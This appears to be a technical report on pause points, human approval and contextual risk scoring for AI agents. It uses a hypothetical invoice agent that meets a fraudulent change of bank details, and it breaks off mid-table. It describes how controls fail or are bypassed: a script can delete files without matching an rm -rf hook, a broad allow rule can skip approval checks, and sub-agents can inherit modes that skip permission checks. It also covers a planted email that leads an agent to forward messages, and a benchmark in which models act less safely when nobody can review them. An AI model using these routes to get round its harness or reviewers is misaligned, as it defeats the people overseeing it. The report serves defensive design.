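# Pause points and contextual risk evaluation in AI agent deployments

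## What are pause points and contextual risk evaluation?

Pause points and contextual risk evaluation are two controls on AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal. A pause point is a defined step or condition at which the agent waits, usually for a person, and can later resume. Contextual risk evaluation judges how risky an action is based on its circumstances as well as its type. The two work best together because the evaluation identifies which actions need review, and the pause gives someone time to review them before the agent carries them out.

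### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the software to do something, such as write a file or make a payment. The software executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message. A single user request may involve hundreds of tool calls.

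The harness is the software around the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the structure that governs what the model can access, how it may act and who can observe it. The harness matters for control because it separates request from execution. When the model outputs a request for a payment, for example, the payment happens only if the harness makes it.

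The example throughout is a hypothetical agent that a wholesaler uses to handle about 400 supplier invoices a month. It can read the invoice inbox, edit supplier records and pay suppliers from the company's bank account.

If a chatbot gives a bad answer, a reader can often catch it before acting on it. *Agentao* (2026) says agents differ because they produce side effects. By the time the invoice agent reports that it has paid fourteen suppliers, the money has left the account. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) lists payments, final submissions and updates to authoritative records among the actions that are hard to undo. Yet most safety mechanisms for such agents react only after errors appear, according to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

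Zhou and colleagues count review after an agent acts among the common forms of oversight. It suits drafts and other work that a reviewer can discard, but it suits bank transfers poorly because they are hard to reverse.

### What counts as a control

A control is a specific check or limit with four parts: a known trigger, a decision-maker, a place of enforcement and a testable result. A prompt instruction to be careful with large payments fails on all four. "Large" is undefined, the model decides whether it has been careful enough, nothing outside the model enforces the instruction, and it is hard to say what would count as passing a test.

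*Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. When the agent calls the bonus-payment tool, the call triggers a software wrapper that checks the required fields before the tool runs. The wrapper finds two employees who match the name and no reason for the bonus, so it blocks the call and returns an error that names the missing fields. Once the user has clarified which Sarah they mean, another check searches the conversation for explicit approval, finds none and blocks the call again. Anyone can test this by submitting an incomplete request and checking whether the payment goes through.

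Where limits are enforced matters, because a model may ignore or misread its instructions. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, built a prototype with a layer of software between the agents and their tools. In one set of runs, they deliberately showed every agent all the tools but kept each agent's permissions narrow. Over 25 runs of each of three scenarios, the agents proposed 56, 45 and 86 actions outside their permissions, and the layer refused every one. Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present these counts as a security evaluation, and nobody was attacking the system, but the runs do show a limit outside the model holding when agents tried to exceed their permissions.

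That layer can allow a proposed action, block it, alter its content (for example, by removing confidential details) or hold it for a human. Only holding it is a pause. After a block, the agent gets a refusal and continues its run.

### Pauses, stops and who starts them

A stop point is a defined step or condition at which the run ends and does not resume by itself. Zhou and colleagues report that production harnesses set maximum numbers of steps, cost ceilings and time limits, because an agent loop can otherwise run indefinitely. If the invoice agent hits its cost ceiling, the run ends, and somebody has to start a new one for work to continue. If the agent is waiting for a clerk to approve a payment, the request stays open and the agent can continue from where it left off.

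Pauses differ in what triggers them. A *checkpoint* always happens at a fixed step. Safin and Balta's definition requires it to be unconditional, so the agent waits no matter how good its output is or how confident it is. At the wholesaler, the finance manager might personally release each Friday's batch of payments, even after a year without a mistake. The advantage is that an auditor knows exactly where to look for the review. IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, recommends that organisations define checkpoints with human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions.

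An *escalation* is a pause that the agent itself starts because it judges that it should not continue alone. For example, an agent might escalate when two suppliers have the same name and an invoice could belong to either. Safin and Balta recommend escalation where the agent's reliability varies and the designer cannot say in advance which cases will need a person. Routine cases can proceed without a pause, but escalation works only if the agent notices that something is wrong.

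Agents don't always notice when a situation calls for more care. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models records of agents at work that stopped just before a risky decision, and asked for the next thought and action. They also edited the scenarios, changing one source of risk at a time. One would want an agent to take more care when nobody can review an action before it takes effect, but when the researchers removed the chance for review, 52.3% of the cases that models had handled safely in the original became unsafe. A panel of language models graded the responses, and the researchers checked the grading against human judgements.

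So there is a case for pauses that do not depend on the agent's own judgement. A *risk-triggered pause* is one that the harness imposes when its evaluation of an action calls for it. This report adds the term to Safin and Balta's pair because the harness, not the agent, starts the pause. *SemaClaw* (2026) similarly separates permission requests, which the runtime raises when the agent tries to use a restricted tool, from questions that the agent asks because it lacks information. Luo and Leon-Garcia likewise identify three sources of human review: the application's specification, an agent's request, and the coordinating software when it detects unusual behaviour or rising cost.

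The word "escalation" has no settled meaning in this literature. Zhou and colleagues use it for any halt on a risk signal, regardless of what detects it. Safin and Balta's own example of escalation is a borderline case. A public body used an agent to route incoming documents, and the system sent a document to an expert whenever a classifier's confidence fell below a threshold. A fixed threshold on a classifier's score looks more like a risk-triggered pause. The distinction matters when a pause fails to happen, because someone then has to work out whether to fix the agent's judgement or the harness's rule.

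### Judging an action in its context

The same tool call can be routine in one situation and disastrous in another. A list of dangerous tools, such as one that requires approval for payments but not for reading the inbox, is easy to write but misses this difference. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) point out in *Contextual Agent Security* that whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, why the user wants it deleted and whether the account is for work or personal use. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) give the example of two identical commands to delete a file, one a legitimate clean-up and the other an attack. They conclude that security is a relation between an action and its context, so inspecting the command alone can't show whether it is safe.

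An action's risk also depends on the steps before it. Luo and Leon-Garcia note that an agent may have good reason to read a database, but that the same read may be a leak if the agent then messages an outsider. *Sapien* (2026) criticizes fixed lists of permitted actions because they cannot account for such changing circumstances.

What should go into the judgement? AURA-Eval uses six factors. One concerns what the action does directly: how much money it moves, or what data it exposes. The others concern the conditions around it:

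- how many people or things it touches
- how vulnerable they are
- how much else depends on the component it changes
- whether anyone can intercept it
- whether anyone can restore the earlier state afterwards

Safin and Balta treat this last factor, reversibility, as a property of the action itself. In either scheme, a manager's signature does not make a payment easier to recover.

An action can be permitted and still be risky. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) proposes four checks at every step: who issued the command, whether the overall task is sanctioned, whether this action serves it, and whether information stays within its proper boundaries. If the wholesaler owes a supplier a large sum, the payment could pass all four checks, but a mistyped account number would still be expensive.

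There is some early evidence that policies tailored to context can block more unwanted actions than a fixed policy while letting an agent complete nearly as much work. Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent 20 file and email tasks under different policies. It completed an average of 14 with no policy, none under a fixed policy that forbade every change, and 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. When a language model wrote a new policy for each task and ordinary code enforced it, the agent completed 12.0. They also planted an email asking the agent to forward security messages. The task-specific policies blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out urgent emails, while the permissive fixed policy did not stop it. This was a small prototype that they tested on their own tasks, and its policies allowed or denied actions instead of scoring their risk.

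### From evaluation to pause

The evaluation has to lead to a decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule. Pause if

*p* < *τ*, or *a* ∈ *A*, or *c* > *B*

where *p* is the estimated probability that the action succeeds, *τ* the minimum acceptable confidence, *a* the action, *A* the set of irreversible actions, *c* the cost and *B* the amount the agent may spend unsupervised. Any one condition is enough.

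If the fixed list *A*, the rule's middle condition, includes every payment, the invoice agent pauses at every payment, regardless of confidence or amount. A clerk would then face about 400 requests a month, nearly all of them fine.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) explains that people click "approve" by reflex if an agent prompts them too often, but the agent can do irreversible damage if it prompts them too rarely. It proposes blocking some actions outright, approving low-risk ones automatically and sending the rest to a human, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage an error would do. This approach depends heavily on sorting the actions well.

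Pause points and risk evaluation are each weak alone. If an evaluation cannot hold an action, its warning about a payment comes after the money has been sent. Without evaluation, an agent pauses either at every action or only where its designer expected trouble. A pause also needs someone to decide whether the action should go ahead. Luo and Leon-Garcia used a script that approved every request, which was reasonable for testing whether their software intercepted the right actions, but a company that ran its agent that way would have no oversight despite the pauses.

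### Where pauses fall at each level of autonomy

How often an agent should wait depends on how much independence its developers want it to have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | Where the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Before any action, until the user asks for it or approves it |
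| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | When the user takes over, or when it needs help with an obstacle |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads; the user gives direction and feedback | When it presents a plan or needs the user's knowledge or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone between approvals | At consequential actions, missing credentials and failures it cannot resolve |
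| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Nowhere; the user has only an emergency off-switch |

The risk-triggered pause fits best at level 4, where the agent does nearly everything and the difficulty is choosing the exceptions. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential. With contextual evaluation, the harness makes part of that judgement instead of the agent. At level 5, the user can stop the agent but not pause it. Safin and Balta's adaptation of the scale lets the level 5 observer intervene, so two systems described as "level 5" may give their users quite different powers. Safin and Balta also apply the levels to each step separately, so adding a checkpoint moves that step towards level 4 and removing it moves the step towards level 5.

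The "user" in this scheme may be another AI agent, so an approval step does not guarantee human approval. This is another reason to specify who makes the decision in each control.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action, or let a limited one run unattended on a simple task. Architectural maturity, meaning how developed and dependable a system's technical structure is, also does not determine where the agent pauses.

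### One payment, without the controls and with them

Suppose the wholesaler has bought boxes from Harrow Packaging for six years, with invoices of around £6,000. An email arrives with a Harrow invoice for £18,400 and a note that Harrow has changed banks.

Without the controls, the agent reads the email, replaces the bank details in Harrow's record and requests the payment. The harness executes each call as it comes, and the agent's final message lists the invoice as paid. A few weeks later, the real Harrow asks why it hasn't been paid. The log of the run is complete and accurate, and it shows how the wholesaler came to pay a fraudster.

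With the controls, the agent reads the same email and makes the same requests. The harness saves the new bank details as a pending change, which a person can discard without touching the real record. Safin and Balta call this technique write staging. When the agent requests the payment, the harness holds the request and evaluates it. The amount is three times the usual, the account number came from an outside email minutes earlier, and a transfer would be hard to recover. The evaluated risk is above the wholesaler's limit, so the harness pauses the run. A fixed list would have held or allowed this payment along with all the others.

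A clerk now sees the amount, both account numbers and the email. She rings Harrow on the number in the old record, learns that it has not changed banks, and rejects the payment. The harness discards the pending change and returns a refusal to the agent, which goes on to the next invoice. If she had approved the payment without ringing, the pause would only have delayed the transfer of £18,400 to the fraudster by a few minutes. The wholesaler can test the arrangement at any time by sending in a dummy invoice with altered bank details and checking that no money moves before the clerk has answered.

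## How does an agent pause and resume?

An agent that is waiting for approval is usually not running. While the wholesaler's clerk was on the phone to Harrow Packaging, the invoice agent existed only as saved data: the conversation so far, the payment the model had requested, and a marker showing that the payment needed approval. To resume the agent, the harness loads this data and continues from there. Long waits therefore use little computing power, but the supplier's record, the bank balance and even the agent's software can change before the agent resumes.

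### One payment, step by step

1. The model replies with a tool call to pay £18,400 to the account number in the email.
2. The harness evaluates the call and records it as pending instead of executing it.
3. The harness saves the state of the run.
4. It sends an approval request to the clerk.
5. The request stays open until she answers or a time limit passes.
6. She approves, rejects or edits the call.
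7. The harness loads the saved state, acts on her answer, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes nearly the same sequence for the Agents SDK, the company's toolkit for building agents. The same run continues after the answer, however long the wait, so the agent keeps everything it had learned before the pause.

If the clerk rejects the call, the OpenAI toolkit lets the application supply the refusal message the model receives. This is useful because a message explaining that Harrow has not changed banks gives the model less reason to retry the payment with a small change.

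In pseudocode:

```
when the model requests call c in run r:
    if evaluate(c, r) == "allow":
        execute c and continue
    else:
        q = new request(id, r, exact copy of c, expiry time)
        save r and q
        send q to the reviewer
        shut down                        # nothing runs during the wait

when the reviewer answers q, or q expires:
    if q is closed: return
    load r
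    if answer == "edit":
        close q, then evaluate the edited call as a new one
    else:
        if answer == "approve" and the facts behind q still hold:
            result = execute(q.call, key = q.id)
        else:                            # rejected, expired or out of date
            result = refusal, with the reason
        close q
        add result to the prompt and query the model
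```

### Where existing frameworks put the pause

The sequence is similar across the main frameworks, but they attach it to different parts of the system.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* builds the pause into a workflow. In its example, the code checks that the amount of an expense claim is above zero, reports that the claim is awaiting approval, and calls `waitForApproval()` with a seven-day limit. Cloudflare stores the workflow, so a wait can last for months without an agent running. Separate code schedules a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24.

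LangGraph, a framework from the company LangChain, lets a developer pause an agent by calling `interrupt()` almost anywhere in its code, including inside a tool. LangGraph saves the agent's state under an identifier and waits indefinitely for someone to resume the agent by providing that identifier and an answer. LangChain calls the saved state a "checkpoint", which is different from a checkpoint in the sense of a fixed pause.

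In OpenAI's toolkit, a developer can make an agent pause for approval every time it calls a particular tool, or only when a function flags the call based on its arguments. For example, a function that checks for recently changed bank details would trigger a pause based on risk.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a longer chain of checks, which other developers can use through its own SDK. A tool call passes through the following steps in order:

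1. hooks, which are scripts that the developer attaches to events such as a tool call
2. rules that deny a call
3. rules that require someone to be asked
4. the session's permission mode
5. rules that allow a call
6. a function called `canUseTool`, which the developer writes and which can put the question to a person

The order matters because a call that an earlier step approves never reaches the last one. Suppose the wholesaler wrote its check for changed bank details in `canUseTool`, and somebody later added the payment tool to the allowed tools list to reduce prompts. Every payment would then skip the check. Anthropic's TypeScript SDK prints a warning about this combination but doesn't prevent it. A hook is a safer place for the check because it also runs on calls that a later rule would allow.

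AWS, Amazon's cloud business, places the decision in a gateway between the agent and its tools. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions go ahead, notify actions go ahead while alerting an operator, and only approve actions pause to wait for a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends handling this pause with a workflow that issues a token and stops until an approval application returns the token with the reviewer's answer. Only that application holds the credentials to resume the workflow.

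Saving the state is also more reliable than leaving a process running. On AWS's AgentCore service, an agent that blocks while it waits for a reviewer can stop responding to health checks, and the service ends unresponsive sessions after 15 minutes.

### What can go wrong between request and answer

The payment the clerk approves must match the one the harness makes, down to the account number. If the harness stored only the fact that "the Harrow payment" was approved and then asked the model to produce the call again, the new call could contain a different amount or account. It is safer to store an exact copy of the call, show it to her and execute that copy. OpenAI recommends giving the reviewer the exact proposed action. Anthropic describes a related protection in Claude Code for reviews that Anthropic's server performs automatically. If a hook changes an action's input after the review,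 Claude Code can deny the action.

A resumed agent can also apply an answer to the wrong pause. When one block of LangGraph code pauses several times, LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order. If the code skips the first pause when it runs again, LangGraph could apply an approval meant for one payment to another. LangChain therefore tells developers not to skip or reorder pauses within a block. When several branches pause at once, developers should match each answer to its pause by identifier.

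Standing approvals are deliberately less tied to the exact arguments a person reviewed. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an option to approve a tool for the rest of a run. If a clerk had chosen that option on the payment tool for a £40 invoice, they would also have approved the £18,400 payment. AWS advises binding each standing approval to a specific command, parameter shape or resource, and never issuing one that covers every future operation of a type. By that standard, OpenAI's option is unsuitable for any tool that moves money.

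Circumstances may change while the agent waits. If the clerk answers Friday's request on Monday, a colleague may have paid the invoice by hand over the weekend, or Harrow may have withdrawn it. LangChain recommends rereading prices, stock levels and policies after a long wait, before the action that depends on them. The agent's code may have changed too. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with the saved state and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed alongside the new one, so that an old request resumes on the software that created it.

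Resuming can also repeat work. LangGraph restarts the whole block of code that paused, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. Suppose a block adds a pending bank-details change to Harrow's record and then pauses for approval of the payment. When the clerk answers, the block starts again and adds a second pending change. LangChain recommends putting such side effects after the pause or in a separate block.

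Even with the payment moved after the pause, the harness might pay Harrow twice. This happens if it crashes after the bank accepts the payment but before recording it, and then retries the step. The usual protection is to make the operation *idempotent*, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. In the pseudocode, the harness sends the request's identifier to the bank as a key. A bank that supports such keys recognises the second instruction as a repeat and ignores it.

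In LangGraph, `interrupt()` pauses an agent by raising an exception, the signal that programs normally use for errors. If a developer wraps the call in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception before it reaches the runtime, and the agent doesn't pause. This mistake is easy to miss in code review because the call to `interrupt()` is there, but a test with a dummy invoice would reveal it.

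#### When nobody answers

A system needs a safe default for when a review's time limit expires. OpenAI recommends refusing the action ("failing closed") if a review times out or becomes unavailable. AWS describes blocking the operation as the typical fallback, after an attempt to reach a second reviewer. LangGraph's indefinite wait is safe only in that no money moves, and a forgotten request leaves a genuine supplier unpaid. AWS lists workflows without time limits among the patterns to avoid.

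Even with good tools, developers can easily get the default wrong for when nobody answers. Cloudflare's sample for time limits treats an empty answer as an expired wait and raises an error. The basic expense sample lacks that check and goes straight from the wait to processing the claim. If an expired wait does return an empty answer, a developer who copied only the basic sample would have a system that pays any claim that nobody answers within a week.

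#### When a sub-agent makes the call

Agents can start other agents to do part of the work, so a pause that covers only the main agent can be bypassed. In OpenAI's toolkit, approvals apply to the whole run. If the invoice agent delegates a batch of invoices to a sub-agent and the sub-agent requests a payment that needs approval, the request appears on the main run and waits there. The toolkit also has automatic checks called guardrails, but input guardrails run only for the first agent in the chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

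Claude Code's sub-agents inherit several of the main session's permission modes. If the main session is in plan mode, which blocks edits until someone approves a plan, its sub-agents stay in plan mode even if their own settings are looser. But they also inherit the mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and Anthropic warns that a sub-agent may behave in a less constrained way than the main agent.

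### What a reviewer must see

An approval request that shows only the proposed action turns the review into a formality, according to AWS. Its two sets of guidance and OpenAI's together suggest the following contents, here filled in for the Harrow payment:

- the exact action: £18,400 to Harrow, with the full account number
- the reason for the pause: three times the usual amount, and bank details that changed minutes earlier
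- the sources: the email and Harrow's previous record, so that the clerk can compare the two account numbers
- what the agent has already done in this run, including the pending change to the record
- the agent's stated reasoning
- the likely consequences, and whether anyone could recover the money
- the deadline, and what will happen if she doesn't answer

The reasoning deserves less weight than the rest because the model wrote it after reading the fraudster's email and may be repeating the email's story about a change of bank. AWS raises the same problem for automatic risk classification, where hostile text could cause a language model to label a request as low-risk.

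AWS and OpenAI differ on how much detail to give the reviewer. AWS recommends storing the full context and highlighting the key factors, while OpenAI recommends including only the context that the reviewer needs. A request can do both if it opens with the two account numbers and links to the rest. OpenAI also notes that a single approval for an agent that operates a computer's screen can cover a sequence of actions, such as moving the pointer and then clicking. If the interface displayed only the first action, the reviewer would approve the click without having seen it.

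The harness should record the answer as well. AWS asks for the reviewer's identity, the operation, the decision, its rationale, and the times of the request and the response.

### Pausing on the plan, the action or the output

The Harrow pause came immediately before an action. A system can also pause earlier, on the agent's plan, or later, on its finished output.

GitLab, which makes software-development tools, argues that the most valuable checkpoint for a coding agent is usually a review of its plan. Once the agent has written the code, it has settled the approach, scope and assumptions, and a reviewer can catch implementation mistakes but rarely reverses a bad plan. GitLab would have a person approve the approach, success criteria and edge cases before the agent starts coding, then check more lightly whether the agent kept to them. It offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible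 for software, where a team can discard bad code and the main loss is time.

Approving a plan in advance works badly for invoices. "Read the inbox and pay what is due this week" is a good plan, and the clerk would approve it every week, but the problem is in an email that the agent has not yet opened. A pause before the payment is the first point at which anyone can see the amount and account number together.

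Approving a plan can also determine whether the agent routinely pauses for human review later. When Claude Code presents its plan, the user can approve it and then review each edit individually, or approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscription plans from 14 August.

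Pausing before the final output is released suits work where the output itself could cause harm, such as a letter to a customer or a published report. OpenAI's output guardrails can validate or redact it before it leaves the system, and a person could review the output at the same point. This is too late for the invoice agent, which has already made its payments by then.

### Seven points at which to intercept an agent

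Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, divides the agent's loop more finely. In this design, one component, the reasoning plane, judges what the agent intends to do. Four others enforce the judgement through the company's existing controls on networks, identities, devices and data. The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points:

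| Point | What the system can check | In the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan formation | The plan as a whole, including its combined effects | Read the inbox, update records, pay what is due |
| 2. Context retrieval | What material the agent may read | Emails from outside the company |
| 3. Tool selection | Whether the agent may use this tool at this stage | The payment tool |
| 4. Argument generation | The specific values in the call | £18,400 and the new account number |
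| 5. Action commit | The complete call, just before it takes effect outside the system | The instruction about to reach the bank |
| 6. Output return | The tool's response, before the agent uses it | The bank's confirmation |
| 7. Audit emission | Whether the record of the action is complete | The log entry for the payment |

Point 5 is the last chance to block an action without undoing anything. Tallam observes that existing systems intercept agents there most often, because it coincides with the tool call. Point 1 gives the broadest view with the least overhead, but most current agent software offers little chance to intervene there. Claude Code's plan mode is a partial exception.

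Tallam calls the full property *stop-anywhere mediation*. It requires the governing software to be present at all seven points and to be able to respond in six ways at each: pause the run, escalate to a person or other authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back to an earlier state. The software may let a whole run proceed without intervening, provided that it could have intervened at every point. Tallam's "escalate" is a risk-triggered pause rather than an escalation in Safin and Balta's sense, because the governing software starts it.

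The requirement is demanding, mostly because of what the system must save. At point 5, for example, it must save the full call, a token that prevents double execution, and a copy of the state before the action. Tallam's inventory of saved state supports all six responses at only four of the seven points, so the architecture as specified falls somewhat short of its own definition. The inventory omits rollback at context retrieval and deferral at argument generation, and the audit stage allows little beyond correcting the record.

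The definition of a pause also has a gap. A pause ends when its condition is met or when an optional time limit runs out, and in both cases execution resumes from the saved state. Tallam elsewhere makes refusal the default when an enforcement component fails, but a developer who used this pause for approvals would still have to specify that an unanswered request counts as a refusal.

The evidence so far comes from a reference implementation of the decision-making core, which reached decisions in a few millionths of a second. Checking at seven points therefore need not slow an agent much, although human review and the slower enforcement components would add delay. Tallam has not yet tested the complete system on a live agent benchmark, and supports the system's central guarantees with structural arguments rather than formal proofs.

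### Write staging

Safin and Balta describe write staging, the technique that kept Harrow's old bank details safe, as having two phases. The agent proposes a provisional record, and a separate step then commits it to the authoritative record.

The commit step needs its own pause or a credential that the agent lacks. Otherwise, the invoice agent can call that step itself and turn a draft into a payment without anyone's involvement. Staging and pausing can be used separately, but they work well together because the agent can prepare all of Friday's payments as drafts and the finance manager can release them in one sitting.

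Some systems don't support drafts. For these, Safin and Balta suggest building an external staging layer, although this adds delay. The wholesaler could keep proposed payments in its own database and send them to the bank only after approval.

The alternative to staging is to let the agent act and reverse the action if it proves wrong. Tallam's rollback pairs each operation with another that undoes it. Staging is simpler where it is available, since nobody has to undo anything. Rollback also fails for actions that can't be undone, and Tallam's example is sending an email. Safin and Balta, however, classed outgoing emails as reversible in the document-routing system they describe, and decided against staging them. Their emails went to people who could correct a misrouted document. A stranger who receives customer data can't correct the mistake in the same way, so whether "send email" needs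 staging depends on who receives it.

### Enforcement in code and instructions in a prompt

Suppose the wholesaler wants to require approval for any payment to a newly changed account. It could write "Always ask before paying an account whose details have changed" in the agent's prompt. Or it could have the payment tool check when the details last changed and, if the change is recent, refuse any call that lacks an approval identifier.

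If the rule is only in the prompt, the model may decide that the change is too minor to count, or believe an email claiming that the finance manager has already agreed. The tool's check gives the same result in both cases. Safin and Balta call such checks *tool fencing* and place them in the tool's own validation layer. Zhou and colleagues add that rules the harness enforces also help organisations because they can exist at several levels, so a company-wide rule can bind every project, whatever a developer writes in a prompt.

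But code enforces only what its author thought to match. Anthropic gives an example of a hook for Claude Code that blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The hook reliably catches that text, but an agent could delete the same folder with a short Python script without triggering it. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit for rules that protect a folder from edits. These rules block the agent's file tools and recognised commands, but a script that the agent runs can still open the files. Anthropic's answer is to have the operating system enforce the restriction, since every program has to go through it to reach a file.

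The wholesaler's equivalent is to give the bank credential only to the component that verifies approvals. A script can then request a payment but cannot make one. If the agent's process could read the credential, a script could bypass the payment tool and every check inside it.

Instructions are still useful for escalations, because no rule in the payment tool can detect cases like the invoice that could belong to either of two suppliers with the same name. General settings can discourage escalation. According to Anthropic, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, though Claude still asks them when the prompt explicitly relies on it doing so. A developer who wants the agent to ask about duplicate supplier names should therefore say so in the prompt, and keep the payment limit in the tool.

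## How does a system judge the risk of an action in its context?

A payment tool performs a simple contextual evaluation if it requires approval when a supplier's bank details have recently changed, because the result depends on both the action and one fact about its circumstances. Most systems that go further assign each tool a fixed risk tier, apply rules, calculate a numerical score or use a second model to judge the risk. All four methods are limited by the quality of the facts they receive.

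### The inputs

Eight kinds of fact do most of the work:

| Input | Lower risk for the invoice agent | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An account the wholesaler has paid for years | An account it has never paid |
| Amount | €300 | €9,400 |
| Reversibility | A pending change to a record | A bank transfer |
| Data sensitivity | A supplier's product list | A supplier's bank details |
| Environment | A test copy of the payment system | The live bank account |
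| Source of the instruction | The finance manager's request | A sentence in an incoming email |
| Authority granted | Paying this week's invoices, as asked | Adding a supplier, which nobody asked for |
| Earlier actions in the run | The agent has only read the invoice | The agent has just replaced the supplier's bank details |

The harness should collect these facts itself instead of asking the agent, which may believe it is working in a test environment while holding the credential for the live bank account. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into automatic checks, uses only facts from real tool results and from what the user has said, not the model's own claims. This helps, but a real tool result can still contain false information, such as the fraudster's email about Harrow's new bank, which the agent gets by reading the inbox.

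So the harness also needs to track where each part of an action came from. *ActGov* (2026) separates permission for a task from permission for a particular argument (a value in a tool call). The wholesaler has authorised the agent to pay Harrow, but nobody with authority supplied the new account number. Checking only whether the agent may pay Harrow would miss the problem.

### Fixed tiers by tool

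The simplest method is to assign each tool a risk tier in advance. Using AWS's three tiers, the wholesaler might let the agent read the inbox freely, notify someone when it edits a supplier's record, and require approval for payments.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, provides basic terms for describing such tiers. Each tool can carry four yes-or-no hints: whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. Hints can be wrong, and the specification requires software to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

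Fixed tiers are easy to read and test, and no email can lower a tool's tier. But they leave out nearly everything in the table above, so a payment to Harrow's old account and one to the fraudster's account get the same tier.

Classifying tools is also awkward. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out that many tools do the same job, such as searching the web, while a single GitHub connector can both read proposed code changes and commit new code. They prefer to classify capabilities, such as "business transactions" or "official communication", so that a company doesn't need to rewrite its list whenever it changes search provider. But both Harrow payments are business transactions, so that category is too broad to distinguish them.

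### Rules over arguments and circumstances

Rules can use the values in a call and the facts around it. The wholesaler might write:

```
deny   payments to any account on the blocked list
ask    about payments to an account that changed in the last 30 days
allow  payments up to €2,000 to a supplier on record
ask    about everything else
```

The order in which the harness applies these rules matters. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes applying deny rules first, so that no other rule can override them, and then allow rules, to keep routine requests away from the reviewer. A human decides the rest. Docker, which makes software for running applications, uses the same order for its agents. In Claude Code, however, Anthropic puts the ask rules before the allow rules.

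Suppose the agent requests a payment of €1,900 to an account that changed yesterday. The request matches both the 30-day ask rule and the €2,000 allow rule. In Claude Code's order the payment pauses, but in Docker's order it goes through, because an ask rule there does not override a matching allow rule. Docker advises narrowing the allow rule, in this case to suppliers whose details haven't changed in the last 30 days. A company that copied its rules from Claude Code to Docker without narrowing the allow rule could lose the pause without noticing.

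In Claude Code, a broad deny rule overrides a more specific allow rule, so a company that denies all payments cannot then make an exception for one trusted supplier. The benefit is that denials are dependable, even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Rules give the same answer every time, and they're fast. NOMOS, for example, decides in microseconds without calling a model. Rules can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small pieces of Python code that check a tool call against the current state of a database. In a benchmark that graded the database's final state, these checks could raise the success rate as well as safety, because they blocked changes that would have silently ruined the task.

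Rules require somebody to foresee the circumstances that matter and express them as data. A fixed threshold of €2,000 also treats €1,999 and €2,001 differently, although the risk is practically the same. Even a correct rule can give the wrong result if its input is wrong. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code before use, but in its experiments a language model fills in the values that the code checks. If the model reads "as we told you in March, we have changed banks" and records the change as an old one, the verified code will apply the rule for old accounts to a new account.

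Some policies can't be written as exact rules. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) recommends fixed checks for policies with concrete definitions and model-based checks for fuzzier ones, such as a policy against sycophancy. Code should enforce a spending limit, but an instruction such as "Don't send suppliers anything embarrassing" probably needs a model-based check.

### Numerical scoring

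A scoring system rates an action on several dimensions of risk and combines the ratings into one number. Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a formula for this. (AURA is a different work from AURA-Eval, the benchmark of risky decisions.) The raw score is:

*γ* = Σ *u* × (Σ *q* × *s*)

The inner sum runs over the contexts, the circumstances relevant to the action. Each context has a risk score *s* between 0 and 1 and a weight *q*. The weights within a dimension add up to 1, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the risk scores. The outer sum multiplies each dimension's average by *u*, the importance of that dimension, and adds the results. Dividing *γ* by the sum of the *u* weights and multiplying by 100 gives a score from 0 to 100.

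Here is the formula applied to the £18,400 Harrow payment, with invented scores and equal weight on the two contexts:

| Dimension | Importance *u* | New account | Unusual amount | Average | *u* × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Consent | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

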